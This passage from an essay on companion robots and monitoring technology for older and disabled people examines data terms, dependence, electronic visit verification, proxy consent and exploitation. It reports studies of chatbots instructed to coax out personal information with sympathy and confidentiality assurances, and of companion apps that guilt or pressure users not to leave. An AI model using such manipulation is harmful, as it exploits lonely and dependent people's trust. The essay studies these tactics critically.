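| Reminders | The prescription or appointment, and when it is due |
| Conversation that follows on from earlier ones | A stored record of what the person has said |
| Alerts to a relative or nurse | Continuing information about health or movement, and someone to contact |

Some of the companionship may therefore require very little data. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between pet robots, humanoids and voice assistants in how much they reduced loneliness. The estimates were too imprecise to show that a robotic cat is as good as a talking companion, but they give no reason to assume that devices that collect more data help more. In the Tokyo trial, about a quarter of participants' comments about what they liked concerned quizzes and other mental stimulation. An 83-year-old woman said she felt younger when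 the robot called her by her first name, a feature that requires no other personal data.

Other benefits do need a detailed record. Niemiec likes ElliQ partly because it remembers things about him, and Divelbiss is pleased that it remembers her cat's name, Una. Skuler told AARP that one user kept telling the robot she felt unwell. It asked permission to alert her contact, and she went to hospital, where doctors treated her for sepsis. This is the company's own account of a single case, but it shows how a robot that keeps track of a person's complaints might save her life.

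These are all care uses. The trials cannot show whether secondary use helps anyone, because they compare having a robot with not having one. To learn what secondary use adds, researchers would have to give two groups the same robot and let the company reuse only one group's data. Even then they might find no difference, since the benefits of secondary use mostly go to later users. Broadbent and colleagues report that in 2018 and 2019 Intuition Robotics studied how about 200 people used early versions of ElliQ. In some homes, a camera recorded them with their consent. The company used the results to adjust, among other things, how often the robot starts a conversation. Without those results, Niemiec might have had to send the robot away more often.

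Finding out whether a robot helps its users is itself a secondary use of their data. In the ElliQ survey, the company treated its privacy policy and terms of use as consent to share users' data with the researchers, so people agreed to take part in research by agreeing to have the robot. Murayama and Takase got each participant's written consent to the study, and did not analyse what anyone had said to the robot, to protect participants' personal information.

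## How dependence lets a provider ask for more data

People who can manage without a service can refuse terms they dislike, but someone with no other help may accept a much broader request for data.

### One service and two data requests

Suppose a companion service costs its provider $30 a month to run and is free to use. A woman with no other help values the service at $400 a month. If she also had home visits, she would value it at only $100, since a visitor would give her much of the same company and prompting.

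In return, the provider can make a narrow data request or a broad one. The narrow request might cover which features she uses and when, so that the provider can improve them. She would need to be paid at least $40 a month to accept it, and it is worth $70 a month to the provider. The broad request might also cover her conversations, which the provider would train models on and share with business partners. She would need at least $250 a month to accept that, and it is worth $150 a month to the provider.

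| Her situation and the request | Her gain | Provider's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other help, narrow | $400 − $40 = $360 | $70 − $30 = $40 | $400 |
| No other help, broad | $400 − $250 = $150 | $150 − $30 = $120 | $270 |
| Home visits, narrow | $100 − $40 = $60 | $70 − $30 = $40 | $100 |
| Home visits, broad | $100 − $250 = −$150 | $150 − $30 = $120 | −$30 |

Without other help, she gains from either deal and would accept either. The provider earns three times as much from the broad request, so if it sets the terms alone, it will make that one. If she had home visits, she would refuse the broad request, and the provider would have to make the narrow one instead. She cares about her privacy equally in both situations, but someone who saw only that she had accepted the broad terms might conclude that she didn't mind them.

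The broad deal is also wasteful. It costs her $210 more than the narrow one and brings the provider only $80 more, so the surplus falls from $400 to $270. Both would do better with the narrow terms and a fee of $100 a month, which would give her a gain of $260 and the provider $140. They may fail to reach this deal because she doesn't have $100 to spare, or because the provider, like Intuition Robotics, offers no plan with fewer data uses.

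A company usually writes one set of terms for everyone, so the terms a dependent person gets are affected by who the other customers are. In the example, narrow terms bring in $40 from every potential user, while broad terms bring in $120 from each person with no other help and nothing from the rest, who walk away. Broad terms therefore earn more once over a third of potential users have no other help. Below that share, narrow terms earn more, so the people who would walk away protect those who can't. Lonely people who live alone probably get little of this protection from a service designed for them.

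A provider could do better still by making the broad request only to people with no alternative, if it knew who they were. A companion robot can easily find out, because its users tell it who visits and how often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that a merchant may sell corn for more in a town near famine than elsewhere, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. The corn merchant charges the town's going rate, whereas the anchor seller bases his price on one man's predicament. A provider that matched its data terms to each user's isolation would be acting like the anchor seller.

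### What bargaining would change

If she could negotiate, the woman might hope for better terms. Economists often predict the result of negotiations with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It assumes that the two sides bargain equally well, and it picks the option with the largest product of their gains over their fallbacks. If she has no other help and the two data requests are the only options, the products are:

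- narrow: 360 × 40 = 14,400
- broad: 150 × 120 = 18,000

The solution is the broad request, even though moving to it from the narrow one loses her more than the provider gains. Whether that is fair is a separate question. The move triples the provider's gain and leaves her with 42 per cent of hers, so the product of the two gains rises. The provider also has the more believable threat to walk away, because it would give up only $40 by leaving the narrow deal, while she would give up $360.

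The same calculation works for anyone who values the service at *v* dollars. The narrow request gives a product of 40(*v* − 40), and the broad one gives 120(*v* − 250), which is larger when *v* is above 355. But a provider that sets the terms alone can get the broad deal from anyone who values the service at more than $250. Being able to bargain would therefore help a woman who valued the service at $300, but not one who valued it at $400.

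If she could also pay money, the solution would be the narrow request with a fee of $160, which splits the $400 surplus equally. If a payer covered the $30 running cost instead, the provider would gain $70 from the narrow request or $150 from the broad one. The products would be 25,200 and 22,500, so the solution would again be the narrow request. The provider would need less data with the payer's money, but if it didn't have to bargain, it could still get the broad data and would prefer the $150 gain.

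### Why refusing is hard

For many people who need help at home, the realistic alternative is a nursing home. Medicaid generally pays for home care only if a person needs as much care as an institution provides, according to KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026), a briefing from a US health policy organisation. States must cover nursing homes but can choose whether to cover home care, though all currently do. KFF adds that relatives usually can't provide this level of care by themselves.

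Even people who qualify may struggle to find a carer. KFF's *Payment Rates for Medicaid Home Care Ahead of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* found that every state was short of more than one type of home care provider, and 43 were short of five or more. States blamed low payment rates, high turnover and a lack of qualified providers. KFF says lower immigration could shrink the workforce further.

Public money is also getting tighter. KFF's *States' Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending Ahead of H.R. 1 Effects* reports that a 2025 law will reduce federal Medicaid spending by an estimated $911 billion over ten years, or about 14 per cent. During the last major reduction, 40 states served fewer people in home care. ADvancing States' summary of the same brief reports that 34 states already limit how much personal care people can receive in at least one programme.

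In the example, if the state ended the woman's home visits, the value of the companion service to her would rise from $100 to $400. The provider could then switch to the broad request and earn another $80 a month without improving the service. Budget cuts of this kind would make it easier for a company to widen its data terms, though none of these KFF briefs describes a company doing so after a cut.

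A payer can also weaken a person's position by choosing the service for her. If her local council or health plan supplies a device, she can't shop around for one with better data terms, and any loss of privacy is hers, not the payer's. Crowther and McGregor (2022), in *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage*, a report on technology and the human rights of older people, warn that older people may get cheap or free devices only on terms that let others collect, analyse and sell their data. They argue that public and private carers must always offer an alternative without the technology, and that people must be able to change their minds with no effect on their care. *Take me by the hand*, from the British innovation charity Nesta, reports that older people and people in care also want to be able to opt out of sharing data without getting worse care.

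In the example, keeping the home visits available would stop the broad request, but it would not stop a provider that found a way to collect the data without asking. Neumann and Davies, in *Technology as an enabler in preventing social isolation for older adults*, worry that care companies could use a person's need for help to get around her consent, since they can describe almost any data collection as important to her health.

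### Electronic visit verification

Medicaid already ties data collection to care on a very large scale. Electronic visit verification (EVV) records each visit a paid carer makes to a disabled or older person's home, usually through a smartphone app or a telephone call. EVV is much simpler than a companion robot, but people who rely on Medicaid for home care can't easily refuse it, and disabled people have described its effects for years.

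Section 12006 of the *21st Century Cures Act*, which became law in December 2016, requires states to use electronic visit verification (EVV) for personal care, such as help with bathing and dressing, and for home health services. The deadlines were January 2020 for personal care and January 2023 for home health, according to the federal Medicaid website's *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*. A state that misses them can lose up to 1 per cent of its federal Medicaid funding, unless it has made a good-faith effort and run into unavoidable delays. Each record must include the recipient, the provider, the type of service, the location, the date, and the start and end times.

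Congress wanted electronic visit verification (EVV) to prevent fraud. MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, reports in *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019) that convictions of personal care providers and attendants rose by a third between 2012 and 2015. Dishonest carers harm the people waiting for them as well as the taxpayer, so verification can also protect dependent people. But a carer can wash someone without recording the visit's location, so EVV is a secondary use of data that mainly benefits the payer.

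Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021) interviewed 12 disabled people who received personal care and eight carers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas for *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*. Most described difficulties with EVV. Carers had to log in and out at approved locations, which limited what people could do with their help. Sometimes a carer had to finish logging in before helping someone who needed the toilet. Time spent on the system reduced the time for care. Errors also delayed carers' wages, and many of the disabled interviewees thought this discouraged people from taking or keeping such jobs. If they are right, EVV may cause some people to lose their carer as well as their privacy.

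The law does not require some of the most intrusive features. It requires the place of a visit, for example, but not GPS tracking. Some states' systems use GPS anyway, and advocates pointed out that it could follow a disabled person and her carer to the shops. Other systems use voice recognition, which can fail if someone has a speech disorder. The six required facts are like the narrow request in the example, and location tracking and voice recognition are like the broad one. A state can add these features without losing many users, because users would have to give up their home care to avoid them.

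Disabled people's organisations objected early on. The National Council on Independent Living, which disabled people run, opposed an EVV requirement in an earlier bill as "little more than a handout to EVV companies". In The Mighty (2018), a disabled Medicaid user living in a state that had not yet introduced EVV wrote that Ohio had given care recipients a device they had to take everywhere. Scalia (2019), in *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) Is Here*, pointed out that local rules or care agencies had made EVV part of many disabled people's lives before the federal deadline. Complaints continued after the deadline. The Mighty's *How Electronic Visit Verification Is Violating Privacy Rights and Costing Taxpayers Billions* (2022) describes wide criticism of GPS and biometrics for restricting people's freedom of movement. Mateescu, in *Electronic Visit Verification*, interviewed 20 carers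 and service recipients across the country and found that tracking carers also tracked their clients, which had a chilling effect on the clients' daily lives.

Small interview studies and campaigners' articles can't show how common each problem is. Some of the people Miller and colleagues interviewed also thought EVV could be more accurate than paper timesheets, and useful for older people whose cognitive limitations kept them from checking on their carers. The Cures Act bars anyone from reading its EVV requirement as limiting a person's choice of carer or impeding how care is delivered, so Congress presumably did not intend many of the effects people describe.

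The savings look modest. Miller and colleagues report a forecast of $290 million in savings over ten years and an estimate that EVV affects 4.8 million people, or about $6 per person a year. KFF counts 298 fraud convictions involving personal care attendants in the 2024 financial year, down from an average of well over 400 a year between 2015 and 2022, before EVV was fully in place. Some of that fall may reflect less fraud, but convictions also depend on how many cases investigators pursue. The federal health department's inspector general has a project, *Use of Electronic Visit Verification Data for Medicaid Personal Care Services*, on how states use the records.

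Once a payer has such a system, it can extend it to more people. Colorado had exempted carers, some of them parents, who live with the person they look after. In early November 2026, Wood (2026) reported in *'Medicaid's always got a bullseye on its back'* that carers feared ending the exemption could force families to choose between pay and urgent care. Three weeks later, Wood (2026) reported in *Parent caregivers worry about an uncertain future* that the state was going ahead and expected to save more than $50 million from this change and cuts to home care services. These families have a particularly weak fallback because a disabled person can't easily replace a parent as their carer.

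### What people tell a friendly chatbot

The woman in the example knows that the broad request costs her $250. If she thought it cost only $80, she would accept it even with home visits available. She would expect to gain $20 but would lose $150. Anyone can misjudge the cost, and someone with impaired decision-making may do so more easily. A companion's manner can also make the cost seem smaller than it is.

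Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how a chatbot's manner affects what people tell it. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary chatbot, and the other three told the chatbot to collect personal information in different ways. The direct chatbot simply asked for it. The user-benefit chatbot dealt with the person's question before asking. The reciprocal chatbot did the same, and also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured the person of confidentiality. Participants learned the study's purpose only afterwards.

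All three data-seeking chatbots collected much more personal information than the ordinary one. The reciprocal version collected less than the direct and user-benefit versions, but people were far less wary of it. They trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and found its questions about as relevant and justified. One participant said of a direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated," whereas nobody reported any discomfort with a reciprocal one.

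People also gave the reciprocal chatbot more honest answers. Zhan and colleagues confirmed 40 cases of false information, mostly by comparing what participants had said with their profiles on the recruitment website. In 33 of these cases, the participant had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, and in only four to a reciprocal one. A company that wants accurate data may gain more from a small amount of truthful information than from a larger amount that is partly false.

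The trial does not show which part of the reciprocal chatbot's behaviour reassured people. If it was the assurance of confidentiality, a rule against false assurances would do a lot to protect users, but if it was the sympathy, protecting them would be harder, since sympathy is much of what people want from a companion. ElliQ's users can confide in the robot without its maker copying these malicious instructions, because even a kind question about yesterday's stomach ache invites the user to say more about her health.

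People seem to disclose more in conversation than on a form. Zhan and colleagues asked people to fill in a form in return for a more personal chat, and 24 per cent gave some information. More than 90 per cent of those who talked to a data-seeking chatbot gave some. These chatbots kept asking, though, so persistence may explain some of the difference.

Zhan and colleagues did not analyse older or disabled people separately. Their participants were aged 19 to 75, with an average age of 37, and all had used chatbots before. Each participant had only one session. After a year with a robot, a person might trust it more, or might have learned what not to tell it.

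### Attachment and the cost of leaving

As people grow fond of a companion, they have more to lose by giving it up. Suppose the woman with home visits takes the service on narrow terms, and after a year it is worth $300 to her because she would miss it. If the provider then switches to the broad request, she still gains $50 by staying, so she accepts terms she would have refused at the start, and her home visits no longer protect her from them. A provider that wants broad terms might therefore benefit from starting with narrow ones.

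Some companion apps try to keep people from ending even a single conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In 200 conversations per app, a language model posed as a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. The researchers then checked how the companion replied, looking for emotional manipulation. In some replies, it complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. In others, it claimed to be hurt, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or refused to let the user go.

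| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 per cent. Flourish is a wellbeing app from a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and it had no paid extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can politely let people leave, and is consistent with the suspicion that the other apps' business models influence their replies.

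De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. People who received a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and left after 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Even the least effective reply, which begged them to stay because the chatbot existed only for them, quadrupled the number of messages. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Many people kept replying politely while repeating that they had to go.

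These results are weaker evidence about attachment than they might seem. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, promising one more thing worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the trick does not depend on a long relationship. It delayed people by little more than a minute, and they wrote about 17 words in that time, which is not much data. The extra words would add up over months of daily conversations if the trick kept working.

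Delaying a goodbye also doesn't necessarily make people less likely to give up the app. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read an imagined goodbye and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, did not raise the rating, so a company could use it without annoying many customers.

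De Freitas and colleagues cite research on Replika that is closer to what a long-standing user might feel. When the company removed an erotic role-play feature, users described something like grief. An ElliQ user who rejects a new privacy policy could lose her whole companion rather than part of it.

The average age in these experiments was between 42 and 46, and De Freitas and colleagues report no separate results for older or disabled people, so their findings may not carry over to these groups. Neumann and Davies reviewed research on older adults and found that social contact plays a growing part in what older people will trade their privacy for, which gives some reason to expect a stronger effect. Many older people also take "private" to mean "secret", so they may not think of ordinary conversation as something to protect. But wanting company can also make people harder to persuade. Neumann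 and Davies mention older adults who refuse to bank online because they want to keep seeing the staff at their local branch, and people like that may not want a robot at all.

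## Consent by dependent people and on their behalf

In the companion service example, the woman with no other help agrees to a broad data request that she would refuse if she still had home visits. But agreement gives permission only under certain conditions, and dependence makes several of them hard to meet.

### Four conditions for valid consent

According to a theory from medical ethics by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, consent is valid only if the person is competent to decide, understands its possible consequences well enough, and agrees intentionally and freely. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve apply this theory to social networks, which also provide a service in return for personal data, in *What Makes Personal Data Processing by Social Networking Services Permissible?* (2022).

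The person needs only a rough idea of how the exchange might help or hurt her, so that she can weigh the risk. Even that is difficult with personal data, because software can infer things from them that few people would guess. A woman may know that her robot records what she says without suspecting that a change in her speech could be a sign of dementia. Sometimes the company can't tell her enough either. *Informed consent in the age of smart technologies* (Leikas, Halkoaho and Lanne, 2024), which draws on a discussion with nine Finnish researchers on ageing, ethics and regulation, concludes that those who collect data may not know in advance every purpose the data will serve. The paper argues that consent should be a continuing process, in which a company asks again before it uses old data in a substantially new way. Asking again is less useful once the company has anonymised a person's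 data, because she can no longer withdraw them.

Dementia affects competence unevenly. Someone may follow an explanation in the morning but not in the evening, or understand a fall alarm but not the training of an AI model. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 therefore tests whether a person can make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. Consent given while setting up a robot may apply for years, and a user whose dementia progresses may lose the ability to withdraw it. People without impairment also make poor decisions about data. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve cite research showing that people underestimate the non-monetary drawbacks of free services and tend to keep default settings. An older woman who gets her robot free from a public agency may well underestimate what she is giving up.

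Consent may not meet the condition of intention even when someone signs up for a robot deliberately. A person who presses "agree" to get her pill reminders may not mean to give anyone access to her conversations. Leikas and colleagues also warn that a person with a memory disorder may seem to agree to a device while meaning something else.

The requirement that consent be free is weak. It rules out coercion and manipulation, but Wolmarans and Voorhoeve point out that a company does not coerce people just by insisting that they accept all its terms or go without the service. A dependent woman's consent to such terms may therefore count as free, however badly she needs the help.

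People can fear losing their independence even when nobody has threatened it. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, older participants worried that if their children learned too much about their activities, the children would "have the talk with them" about leaving home. Someone with this fear might refuse a useful sensor, or accept one she dislikes to prove she is coping.

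### Proxies and supported decisions

A proxy deciding for a dependent person may try to work out what she would have chosen, or may choose what seems best for her. Leikas and colleagues suggest looking at her life history when her memory has deteriorated too far for informed consent. This works better for some questions than others. Her family may know that she always hated being photographed, but she has probably never said whether a company may train a speech recogniser on her voice.

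A proxy who considers only the dependent person's interests has a good reason to accept a fall alarm, but usually no reason to let its maker use that person's data to find new customers. If the alarm isn't available without this use of the data, a conscientious proxy may have to accept both. The proxy's signature shows that the whole package is better for the dependent person than no alarm, not that this use of the data is good for them.

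Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. A supporter can explain the options, help the person communicate and give her more time, but the person herself makes the decision. If serious efforts fail to establish what she wants, the committee says that others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their view of her best interests. Not every country accepts this reading. Australia and Canada, for example, joined the convention on the understanding that they could keep some substitute decision-making.

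Suppose a woman with moderate dementia tells her son to take "that eye" out of her living room. As a proxy acting in her best interests, he might leave the camera where it is because she has fallen twice. As a supporter, he would find out whether she objects to being filmed or just dislikes how the camera looks. He might show her a floor sensor instead, and would accept her answer if she still said no. One risk of supported decision-making is that he can easily steer her towards the option he prefers by choosing which ones to explain. If she can no longer express any view, he will have to interpret her wishes, much as a proxy would. But he would still be trying to work out what she wants, and a very private person might refuse the service even if it would do her good.

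People can still value privacy after they lose the capacity to decide. *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care* (Buhr, 2025), which draws on interviews with 12 people with dementia and 15 relatives who cared for them, found that privacy mattered to people's wellbeing even apart from their autonomy. Relatives can help preserve it, for example by managing a person's information or helping her stay at home. But many products make little provision for these relationships. Future of Privacy Forum's *Tech to Support Older Adults and Caregivers*, which draws on a review of 50 products, reports that a relative, home aide or neighbour often agrees to the data practices instead of the older adult. Some of these people may have no formal authority to decide for her.

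### What mothers and their children want

The best evidence of how relatives misjudge a person's wishes comes from *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019). Berridge and Wetle interviewed women who lived alone, had several chronic illnesses and received meals at home. For ten of these women, they also interviewed an adult child separately. Everyone heard the same descriptions of three monitoring technologies. The women said whether they would consider using them, now or in the future, and the children answered on their mothers' behalf.

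| Technology | Mothers open to it | Children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed about the technology, the child was the one who liked it. Three children were already considering a camera and said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy. One mother worried that a camera would catch her taking food she wasn't supposed to have. Most were concerned about the privacy of romantic relationships, and one mother who rejected the sensors told the interviewer at the end that she was in love.

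Every mother could explain in her own words what each device collected, who would receive the information and how. Yet all ten children thought their mothers would not understand the technologies, and seven thought it unimportant that their mothers understand fully. Nine were confident that they could talk their mothers into accepting monitoring, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted."

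Berridge and Wetle conclude that informed consent is probably easier to get than people assume. That may be true of consent to being watched by a daughter, but they didn't test whether the mothers understood what a company might do with the data, which is much harder to explain. They also recruited only women who showed no signs of cognitive decline, so children's doubts may be better founded in families affected by dementia. The study involved ten pairs discussing devices they didn't have, so it can show what kind of disagreement to expect but not how common it is.

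Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, found more reluctance among adult children. They interviewed 26 people living in Europe, nearly all of them only children with parents in China. A few would install sensors secretly if a parent became seriously ill or developed dementia. One thought a parent's refusal might only mean the parent didn't want to be a burden. But many others considered secret monitoring disrespectful, and one imagined a parent objecting, "You are my child, not my doctor." Another argued that sensors might be less intrusive than a paid carer, because a parent could turn them off more easily than dismiss an employee. The researchers did not interview the parents, so the study can't show whether the parents would agree.

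Monitoring an older person benefits relatives by giving them peace of mind, but the older person loses privacy. A daughter may sincerely believe she is deciding in her mother's interest when she is partly deciding in her own. *Toward better technology for social health in dementia*, a review of recommendations, advises against monitoring people with dementia without their consent.

### Visitors and care workers

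Even perfect consent from the dependent person would not cover other people the system records. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a relative described a system that the local community had installed to stop a man with mild cognitive impairment from getting lost. It also recorded the rest of the family's daily activities in the living room. Older people seem aware of this problem. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* wanted to be able to turn monitoring off to protect grandchildren and other guests.

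Visitors who don't want to be recorded can stay away, though everyone loses something if they do, but a paid carer may have to accept the recording or give up the job. Some of the sons and daughters whom Tian and colleagues interviewed hoped that sensors would prevent carers from mistreating their parents. Preventing abuse is a good reason not to leave the choice entirely to the carer, since an abusive carer would be the most likely to refuse. It might justify letting a relative or investigator look at the recording after an unexplained injury, but it doesn't justify letting the provider train a model on the carer's voice, which the dependent person can't agree to on her behalf.

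### Wolmarans and Voorhoeve's alternative to consent

Wolmarans and Voorhoeve argue against responding to these failures by strengthening consent until it meets all four conditions. To be sure that people understood the exchange, companies would have to test them, which would shut out many people with less education or less experience of technology. Even those who could pass might reasonably object to the effort. By one estimate, just reading the privacy notices of every website a typical American visits would take time worth several thousand dollars a year. Testing could harm dependent people even more, since a woman with mild dementia who failed would lose her pill reminders.

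The theory of autonomous consent also gives too little weight to the options people have. When a well-informed person accepts a dominant company's only terms without being coerced or manipulated, the theory treats the consent as valid and the agreement as acceptable, even if the terms are bad. The theory also evaluates each agreement separately, which leaves out the effects on other people. What one person discloses can reveal things about others, and millions of agreements that each look harmless can give a few companies a great deal of power.

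Wolmarans and Voorhoeve start instead from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that conduct is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reasonably object to a lack of good options. Choices help people get what they want and avoid harm, as when a woman turns off a camera before undressing. They can also express who someone is, as when she decides whom to tell about a new relationship. Being given a choice also shows that others regard her as competent to make it. But a choice is worth less to someone who is badly placed to use it.

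Scanlon would judge a set of options by how a typical person could be expected to fare with it. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve think this is unfair to people who are worse at making choices, because such people are not fully responsible for that difficulty. A recovering gambler, for example, may not realise that accepting targeted advertising will bring casino advertisements. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve would therefore value options by what a particular kind of person can achieve with them, allowing for how likely she is to choose the better ones.

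They give no formula, but the companion service illustrates the idea. The woman with no other help gained $360 a month from the narrow data request and $150 from the broad one. Suppose the provider offers both as settings but starts everyone on the broad one. Suppose also that a user good with menus has a 90 per cent chance of finding the switch to the narrow setting, and a user with memory problems has a 10 per cent chance. If the provider started everyone on the narrow setting, both users would stay there.

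| User | Average gain, starting broad | Gain, starting narrow | Provider's loss from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good with menus | $339 | $360 | $8 |
| Memory problems | $171 | $360 | $72 |

Both users have the same two options. The broad starting point does little harm to the first user. But the change would be worth $189 a month to the second user, much more than the $72 it would cost the provider.

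Whether a company must improve the options it offers depends partly on how much that would burden the company and other people. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve give extra weight to users' interests because users are worse off than the large companies they deal with. They think these companies should present information in a way that many kinds of people will understand, and should spend money finding out whether their services do harm. They would then require less understanding from users. If the options are good enough, an exchange may be permissible even if someone ticked the consent box out of habit.

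This suits dependent people better than a test of understanding would. A person with dementia could keep a helpful service without having to grasp how it processes her data, as long as its options worked well for people like her. A provider could not defend poor terms by pointing out that she has no other help and so gains a lot from them, because Wolmarans and Voorhoeve compare the options a company gives with those it could readily have given. On this view, a provider that could run the same robot on care data alone, at a reasonable cost, should normally offer that choice.

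### Paternalism and the right to refuse

Wolmarans and Voorhoeve accept that experts should sometimes choose for users. Most people can't judge which method of storing data is secure, so they lose little if experts with the right incentives decide for them, and being spared the decision doesn't insult them. But the same reasoning could be dangerous for dependent people, because others are too quick to assume that they can't choose. If a provider had asked the ten children in Berridge and Wetle's study which decisions their mothers could handle, it might have left the mothers very few to make.

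The theory offers some protection against this. It holds that choice matters partly because letting people choose shows that others regard them as competent. Someone whose competence is already doubted therefore has more to lose when others take a decision away from her, especially one about her own bedroom. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve would also rely on research into how people choose, so a son's hunch about his mother would not be enough.

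The right to refuse is less secure. If choices matter partly for their results, someone could argue that a woman who would unwisely refuse a fall alarm is better off if nobody asks her. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve don't argue this. They relax the demand for understanding because it would keep people out of exchanges they want, and that doesn't justify forcing an exchange on anyone. Their examples are also social networks, which people generally join for themselves, whereas a relative or council may put a monitor in someone's home.

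It therefore makes sense to treat agreement and refusal differently. A dependent person's agreement may not be enough to justify an exchange, but her refusal should normally stop any secondary use of her data, even if she is confused about the details, because she can get the same care without it. Refusal is harder to judge when the data is used for her care, since someone who keeps leaving the house at night and getting lost may be in serious danger without a tracker. Overriding her refusal might then be justified as protection, but it would not count as consent or permit the provider to use her location for anything else.

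### Asking earlier and asking again

One way to respect the wishes of people with dementia is to ask them before the disease progresses. In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) developed Let's Talk Tech, a web application that a person with mild Alzheimer's disease completes with a relative or other supporter. It describes location trackers, home sensors, web cameras and companion robots, explains the main risks and benefits of each, and suggests alternatives. The person records which ones she would want and on what conditions, and can change her answers later. Of the 33 pairs who enrolled, 29 completed the study, and most participants found the application clear and balanced.

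*Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the supporters afterwards knew more about the other person's preferences and felt better prepared to make decisions. But *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) reports that they improved more than the people with dementia on several measures. There was no control group, and all but one of the pairs were couples, so it is unclear whether the application would help a mother and daughter who disagree about a camera. MediFind's *Mechanistic Study of the Let's Talk Tech Dyadic Behavioral Intervention* describes a randomised trial that began in February 2025 with a target of 240 participants. The trial follows them for about three months, which is probably too short to show whether families respect the choices once the person who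 made them can no longer defend them.

Others can respect a recorded choice only if they know about it. In Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025), *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, 30 of 32 clinicians said they would want to see their patients' recorded preferences. People may also change their minds. A woman who rejected companion robots might enjoy one at a day centre two years later, and it would be odd to take it away because of what she wrote earlier.

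Asking for consent once may not be enough. Some of the mothers in Berridge and Wetle's study were unsure about monitoring, and the researchers suggest that people may need to try out a device or revisit their decision. Families may put this off, since Berridge (2024) reports that carers are reluctant to involve people with dementia in a difficult conversation, especially if they disagree with each other. In *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia*, Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson (2026) got written consent from people with dementia at the start of a Swedish study and asked for their spoken consent again each time they collected data. A companion robot could easily ask repeatedly too, though people might find a friendly robot hard to refuse.

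The Swedish study gives little reason to assume that better communication aids will solve the problem. It randomly assigned 101 home-care users to discuss their care with picture cards or in the usual way. The two groups felt equally involved in the decisions and equally satisfied. However, both gave high ratings, which left little room for improvement, and many participants did not complete the follow-up. The cards may still have helped people express preferences, since feeling involved is not the same as getting one's way. A much smaller earlier study had found that people felt more involved with the cards, but the larger trial did not confirm this.

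The case for separate consent switches for different recipients rests on what people say they want, not on trials of the switches. Choi (2019), in *In-Home Monitoring and Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults*, interviewed 170 people at senior centres in South Korea. They were more willing to share monitoring data with family and hospitals than with researchers, government agencies or insurers, and about one in eight would not share with anyone. A single "agree" button cannot record such preferences, but Wolmarans and Voorhoeve warn that asking people to consent to every purpose separately can overwhelm them. A provider could instead offer a few switches for different recipients and keep all secondary uses off until the person turns them on, so that the data of someone who never found the switches would not be used for secondary purposes.

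## Tests for whether a beneficial exchange is exploitative

People can validly consent to unfair terms, so consent alone cannot settle whether a provider exploits them. Philosophers have proposed several tests that might, and the companion service example shows how much the tests differ. Compared with no deal, the woman with no other help gains $360 a month from the narrow data request and the provider gains $40. With the broad request, she gains $150 and the provider gains $120. Some theorists look for unfairness in the terms, and others in the way the provider treats her.

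### Dividing the gains

One obvious test is whether the two sides share the surplus equally. The woman gets 56 per cent of the broad deal's $270 monthly surplus and 90 per cent of the narrow deal's surplus, so by this test neither deal exploits her. Applied strictly, the test would classify her as the exploiter, as it would the hiker in the desert.

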